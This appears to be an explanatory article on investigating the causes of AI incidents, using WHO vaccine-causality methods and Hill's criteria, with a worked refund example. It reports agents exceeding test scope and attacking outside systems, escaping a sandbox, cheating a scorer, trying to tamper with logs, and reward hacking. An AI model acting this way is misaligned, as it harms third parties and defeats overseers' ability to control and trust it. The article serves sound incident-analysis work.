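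In a separate incident, however, Mythos 5 went wrong without a hidden misconfiguration. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the model had misbehaved in one of the institute's capture-the-flag tests, for which it had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests. The harm couldn't have happened without that access, but agents also need it for most of their useful work.

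The motivated reasoning that Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found in Mythos 5 resembles Anthropic's diagnosis of its own cases.

The prompt is a more likely cause. It wrongly stated that there was no internet access, which gave the models a false premise to reason from, and it set no limits on where they could look for the flag. In July, Anthropic thought a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the scope in every prompt and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Unlike the statement, the instruction still holds if somebody misconfigures the network.

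A clear scope would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, judging by its response to the operator's note. A clear scope looks less reliable for Mythos 5, which chose its plan more than 60 actions after the opening prompt. Even a reminder given only three turns earlier stopped it in fewer than half of the replays. A rule that was there from the start might have kept it from forming the plan at all, but in the simulated exercises, where the only solutions lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 still did severe harm in most runs.

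The best evidence that the model itself was a cause comes from giving the same transcript to other models. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it held back in about 23% of attempts. Most other Claude models held back in 53% to 67%, and two newer ones, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, did so every time. They all had the same prompt, environment and history, so the difference came from the model. However, the other models were continuing a history they had not written, which may have affected their results.

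Mythos 5 wasn't the worst in every situation, though. When the research model was about to attack its neighbours, Mythos 5 held back in about 38% of attempts, while Opus 5 almost never did. In simulated coding tasks that a model could complete only by leaving its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59% of runs, compared with 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

The balance of causes differs between the incidents. For the early Opus 4.6, the environment explains most of what happened. For Opus 4.7, the cause was a missing scope combined with a careless assumption about permission. For Mythos 5, the open connection made the attack possible, but the model's tendencies made it far more likely than with most other models. Anthropic's September verdict fits this evidence better than its July one.

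### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic found no single root cause of the biased reasoning in its training. If training had rewarded this reasoning, it should have become more common over time. But an AI classifier found mild forms, such as arguing that a shortcut technically obeyed the rules, in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late.

The behavior closest to the incident appeared in only about 0.025% of episodes, in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on a mock website by saying that the site wasn't real. Most of these episodes were computer tasks whose intended solution was broken. Anthropic suggests that a model trained largely in simulations may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. That could explain why Mythos 5 leaned toward that assumption, but other Claude models learned in simulations too.

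A better lead is that the released version of Mythos 5 wasn't trained on some early exercises designed to teach proper boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had also made a version that was trained on them. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation.

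After the incidents, Anthropic went back to a copy saved midway through training and continued with a broader set of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is good evidence that a broader set would have helped. It doesn't show how much the few early exercises would have achieved, though Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed to the incidents.

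Fully explaining the biased reasoning might not be enough to account for the attack. Older models such as Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale, yet Opus 4.6 did severe harm in only 21% of the simulated exercises, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Some other difference, perhaps in recklessness or persistence, must also matter.

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking also contributed. To test this, it trained an Opus model on 80 flawed environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In a simplified simulation of another company's incident, this model attacked outside systems in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models Anthropic tested did. Rewards for cheating can therefore produce this sort of behaviour, but Mythos 5 was one of the eight released models, so the experiment can't show that such rewards caused its attack.

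### Investigations from outside

All of these findings come from Anthropic's examination of its own product. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its reading, and it has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR gets access to transcripts from other periods and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks from around early September and could be extended.

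METR's list of updates contained no report on the incidents by 5 November. This is only weak evidence that METR had not reported on them, because the list also omits an investigation that METR published in August. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate from the investigation of the incidents, though easily mistaken for it. The review was based only on a report written by Anthropic, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

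METR's August investigation concerned the OpenAI models that had hacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym, their hacking test. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages on the board.

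An innocent misunderstanding is a much less plausible explanation for what OpenAI's models did than for the Claude incidents. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw, while the Claude models used a connection that somebody had left open. Anthropic also found no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence in its four cases.

OpenAI published its own technical report in August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that activity leading up to the breach began in May and that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI responded by monitoring its agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely. This monitoring may catch the next attack sooner, but it doesn't identify the cause of this one.

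Impossible tasks in the test may have played a part at OpenAI, as they did at Anthropic. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a reader points to the report's estimate that the intended method could not work on roughly 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs. Another reader objects that OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions, which did not include how and why the activity arose.

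The investigators also relied on AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, though that model had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an AI analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Investigators elsewhere will probably face the same difficulty. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, in a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided models and information.

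The biggest obstacle at OpenAI was that nobody could repeat Anthropic's experiments. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was sensible containment for a model that had just hacked another company, but no one can replay the attack with a clearer scope or a solvable task until OpenAI makes the model available again under controlled conditions.

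## Stating the cause and how sure one is

Any conclusion about the cause of the Hugging Face attack must be provisional as long as OpenAI withholds the model behind it. Most such conclusions are provisional to some degree, and Anthropic revised its own within six weeks. A conclusion holds up better against new evidence if it is made up of separate findings, because a new experiment can then overturn one finding without affecting the others.

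A proposed format separates the trigger, the conditions that made the system vulnerable to it, and the safeguards that should have stopped the harm but didn't. Each finding needs a confidence level and a description of the result that would overturn it. If nobody can think of such a result, as with "the model lacked judgement", the finding is too vague to be useful.

The AI Incident Database hosts a scheme that marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", according to Sidhu and colleagues. Medicine has a finer confidence scale called GRADE, which runs from high to very low. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) explains that GRADE typically starts evidence from randomised trials at high and other evidence at low. Raters then raise the rating for a large effect, or lower it if the numbers are small or the study doesn't closely match the question.

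On a certainty scale adapted to AI incidents, findings from replays would start at high and findings from comparisons of logged sessions at low. A replay finding would drop a level if it came from a single session or relied on simulated tools.

### Borrowing the classes for illness after vaccination

Doctors face a similar problem when someone falls ill after a vaccination, since the vaccine may not have caused the illness. WHO's *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019) sorts the possible causes into five classes. The last column gives a proposed equivalent for AI incidents.

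| WHO class | Example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The vaccine itself | Low platelet count after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | The model's own abilities and dispositions |
| Quality defect | In Lübeck in 1929, 72 of 252 infants died after receiving a contaminated tuberculosis vaccine | A faulty server or poisoned training data |
| Error in use | An abscess after a vaccinator touched the needle | A bad prompt, wrong permissions or a badly connected tool |
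| Stress reaction | More than 800 young people in Jordan felt ill after a school vaccination in 1998, mostly through mass psychogenic illness | None |
| Coincidence | Fever from earlier surgery | Harm that would have happened without the AI system, such as a refund that an employee entered by hand |

A model that behaves differently because it suspects a test looks a little like a stress reaction, but that tendency belongs with the model's other dispositions. It is also harder to distinguish the product from a defect in AI than in vaccines, because a manufacturer can test a vaccine batch against a specification, but no specification covers everything a model should do. People could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI's goblins were a defect or just an unwelcome feature of the product.

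Prompt injection does not fit well into any class in the table. WHO does consider falsified vaccines, which resemble poisoned training data, but vaccines have no equivalent of an attacker giving a model new instructions while it is in use. AI investigators therefore need an extra class for such attacks. They should also classify each finding rather than the whole incident, because AI incidents often have several causes.

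WHO's two categories for open cases are probably more useful than its five causes. A case is indeterminate if there is enough information but the evidence is inconclusive or conflicting. It is unclassifiable if information is missing, and the assessors must then write down what they would need. The last step of EchoLeak is unclassifiable for outsiders because they don't have the model's reasoning, but more records could settle it. Several tests failed to settle whether Kimi K2 Thinking knew that its user would object to a shortcut, so that question is closer to indeterminate and needs a better experiment.

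Verdicts also need a date, because new evidence can change them. WHO gives the example of a person who developed narcolepsy after receiving the flu vaccine Pandemrix. Before researchers established the link in 2010, assessors would have called the case coincidental or indeterminate. They might now attribute it to the vaccine.

### "Can it?" and "Did it?"

WHO separates the question of whether a vaccine can cause an illness from whether it did so in one patient. Doctors can occasionally learn from a repeat exposure, as when one patient developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, within weeks of a tetanus vaccination on three occasions. Replaying an AI incident is also a repeat exposure, and investigators can do it hundreds of times without hurting anybody. But a replay still mainly shows whether the suspected cause can produce the failure, rather than whether it did so in that incident.

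To estimate the answer to "Did it?", the shop can go back to its logs. Sessions with the new model and new connector went wrong 1.0% of the time, compared with 0.047% for sessions with neither. If the two groups are otherwise comparable, about 95% of the wrong refunds in the sessions with both parts would not have happened under the old arrangement:

*(1.0 − 0.047) / 1.0 ≈ 0.95*

That is a reasonable starting estimate for any one of those refunds, but the details of the case can raise or lower it. A refund exactly 100 times too large should raise the estimate because it fits a confusion between dollars and cents, while a $75 refund on a $60 order should lower it.

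### Hill's viewpoints, with and without replay

In his 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease*, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before treating an association as causal: its strength, its consistency across studies, its specificity to one exposure and one illness, the order of events, a gradient (more exposure, more illness), plausibility, coherence with known facts, experiment, and analogy with known causes.

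Replay is an experiment, and a good one makes several of the other considerations redundant. The strength and specificity of an association matter mainly because they make confounding less likely, and a replay that changes only one part removes most confounders. The order of events is also clear, because the investigator makes the change before the run. If removing a part reliably stops the harm, it matters much less whether the explanation sounded plausible or the incident resembled an earlier one.

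Consistency still matters, because one session may be unusual. Hill gave more weight to similar results from different methods than to exact repetitions, which can repeat the same error. For the shop, agreement between the logs and the replays is therefore stronger evidence than another 200 replays of the same kettle. A gradient can also help, as it did when Kimi took fewer shortcuts when it had fewer errors to fix.

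If the model is gone or the transcripts have expired, investigators have to rely on the association's strength, timing, consistency and gradient (whether more exposure goes with more harm). Shimonovich and colleagues warn that confounding can easily produce a gradient. For example, an agent may do more harm in longer sessions because difficult tasks cause both the length and the harm. They find little use for coherence or analogy, and suggest replacing specificity with a negative control, which is an outcome the suspected cause couldn't affect. If customers whose sessions used the new connector also complained more about late deliveries, they probably differed from other customers in some way the shop hadn't recorded.

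Hill rejected turning his list into fixed rules. He also thought the evidence needed for action should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes. By the same reasoning, a weak suspicion is enough for the shop to cap refunds, but not to accuse its model's developer of using poisoned data.

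### Confirming the cause by removing it

Hill's example of a nickel refinery in South Wales is encouraging for investigators who can't replay an incident. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, compared with one expected from national rates, and another 11 died of nasal sinus cancer, compared with less than one expected. The refinery had made changes in 1923, before anybody recognised the hazard, and no man who started work after that year had developed nasal cancer. Nobody had identified the responsible substance, but Hill was confident that the work had been dangerous.

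The refinery's managers hadn't predicted the fall. The online shop can run a stronger test by writing down its prediction before it applies the fix.

Suppose all 32 wrong refunds that went through the new connector were exactly 100 times too large, and the other eight were small errors. Suppose 200 replays with the extra line about dollars in the connector's documentation produced no errors. The shop now adds the line to the live system and gives every session the new model and connector. Staff continue to hold refunds that exceed the price of the order, so the shop won't lose money if the fix fails.

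Without the new line, hundredfold errors should occur about 100 times in the next 10,000 sessions. The 200 clean replays are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, about a ninth of the original 13%. If the same proportion holds for live sessions, up to about 12 of the 100 errors could remain. The shop therefore predicts between 0 and 12 errors and decides in advance that more than 20 would count against its diagnosis.

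A fall could still be a coincidence. Companies tend to investigate after an unusually bad week, and the next week is often better whatever they do. The shop has two ways to check:

- It gives another 1,000 randomly chosen sessions the old documentation. If the fault is still present, these should produce about ten hundredfold errors.
- It counts the small errors as a negative control, since stating the currency shouldn't affect them. At their earlier rate, 10,000 sessions should produce about five. The chance of seeing none would be under 1%, so their disappearance would suggest that something else had changed, such as the kind of refunds customers request or the way staff search for errors.

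The shop should keep counting after the first good result and start a new count when it changes the model. Mentions of goblins in the output of OpenAI's models became rarer after the company retired the Nerdy personality, then returned with GPT-5.5.

### The refund verdict

Suppose the 10,000 sessions produce a hundredfold error once and a small error six times, while the 1,000 sessions with the old documentation produce a hundredfold error nine times. The shop could then state its verdict as follows.

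**Wrong refunds, 1 to 10 June. Verdict of 20 June, open to revision.**

| Part | Finding | Confidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | On 6 June the shop introduced a connector whose documentation didn't say whether amounts were in dollars or cents | High. Adding the currency stopped the errors in 200 replays and nearly stopped them in live sessions | Hundredfold errors return at the old rate with the currency still stated |
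| Enabling condition | The new model mistakes dollars for cents more often than the old model | Moderate. It failed in 13% of replays against 2%, but all the replays came from one session | Replays of ten other cases find no difference between the models |
| Type of model error | The model made a mistake and wasn't knowingly overpaying | Moderate. Correcting the ambiguity nearly stopped the behaviour | The model requests too much after acknowledging the correct amount |
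| Failed safeguard | The payment service accepted refunds larger than the order | High. A test copy accepted $4,000 for a $40 order | The live service had a limit that somebody had switched off |
| Eight small errors | Undetermined (unclassifiable) | None | Not applicable. The shop needs to replay these sessions |

Any of several changes would have prevented most of the loss, so the verdict includes no single root cause. Limiting refunds to the price of the order is worthwhile even if the rest of the verdict is wrong, because it would also prevent a large refund caused by a planted email.

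### What authorities want to know, and when

The shop's refunds would probably not qualify as a serious incident under the EU's AI Act. A serious incident must involve death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report the infrastructure cases within two days, a death within ten days and the rest within 15 days.

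Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the deadline for most systems on the Act's main list of high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists 2 August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty, so the postponement may not cover incident reports.

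According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office under Article 55. The amendment did not delay the Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which begin on 2 August 2026 according to Mills. Sidhu and colleagues report that the Commission's template for these models starts with simple questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes to the final report.

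Under California's SB 53, developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

Under the California definition, whether an incident must be reported can depend on its cause. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. If nobody has been hurt and the developer decides that the model was confused rather than deceptive, the developer may have nothing to report. Investigators may need months to tell confusion from deception, and the developer has an interest in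 finding that it was confusion.

The OECD's reporting framework, meant as an international benchmark, covers causes in more detail from the outset. It includes a question about whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. Reporters can also describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. These categories make reports easier to compare, but they may encourage reporters to select "human error" before anyone has replayed the incident.

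### Reporting early without deciding early

WHO wants the investigation finished before anyone assesses the cause, because a premature assessment can misclassify the case. A 15-day deadline rarely leaves enough time for this. If Anthropic had needed to give a final verdict 15 days after finding its first three incidents, it would have given the verdict it later withdrew.

Longer deadlines would create other problems, because transcripts expire and other companies may be using the same faulty model. It seems better to keep the deadline short and have the first report describe the harm, the steps taken to contain it, the affected versions and the evidence at risk of deletion. The report can also list several possible causes, mark them undetermined and give a date for the next update. The Commission's staged approach suits such a report better than a form that requires a root cause on day 15.

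Companies sometimes report more than the minimum. OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the AI Act may not have required, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Who should investigate

The developer usually has the logs, the model and the people who understand them. But Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check the developer's internal analysis, and that the developer has poor incentives to share some of its findings. Public incident databases are more independent but lack this evidence. Regulators can demand it, though they may not have enough technical staff to analyse it.

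WHO recommends an independent committee with a range of specialists, working closely with both the vaccination programme and the regulator. A similar arrangement for AI could have the developer preserve the records and run the model, while outsiders choose the questions, select the sessions to replay and write the verdict. The developer could publish its objections with the verdict. METR's agreement with Anthropic provides some of the necessary access, but a company that agrees voluntarily to one investigation can refuse the next. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators access to the model's internals, on the developer's premises if necessary, and publishing part of the evidence.

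Independent investigators can also disagree with each other. In 2017, WHO coordinated a study in India and Zimbabwe to measure how well assessors using its method agreed, and used the results to clarify the manual's questions. AI investigators could run a similar study on the Mythos 5 transcript that Anthropic published, with several teams each writing a verdict before seeing any other team's.
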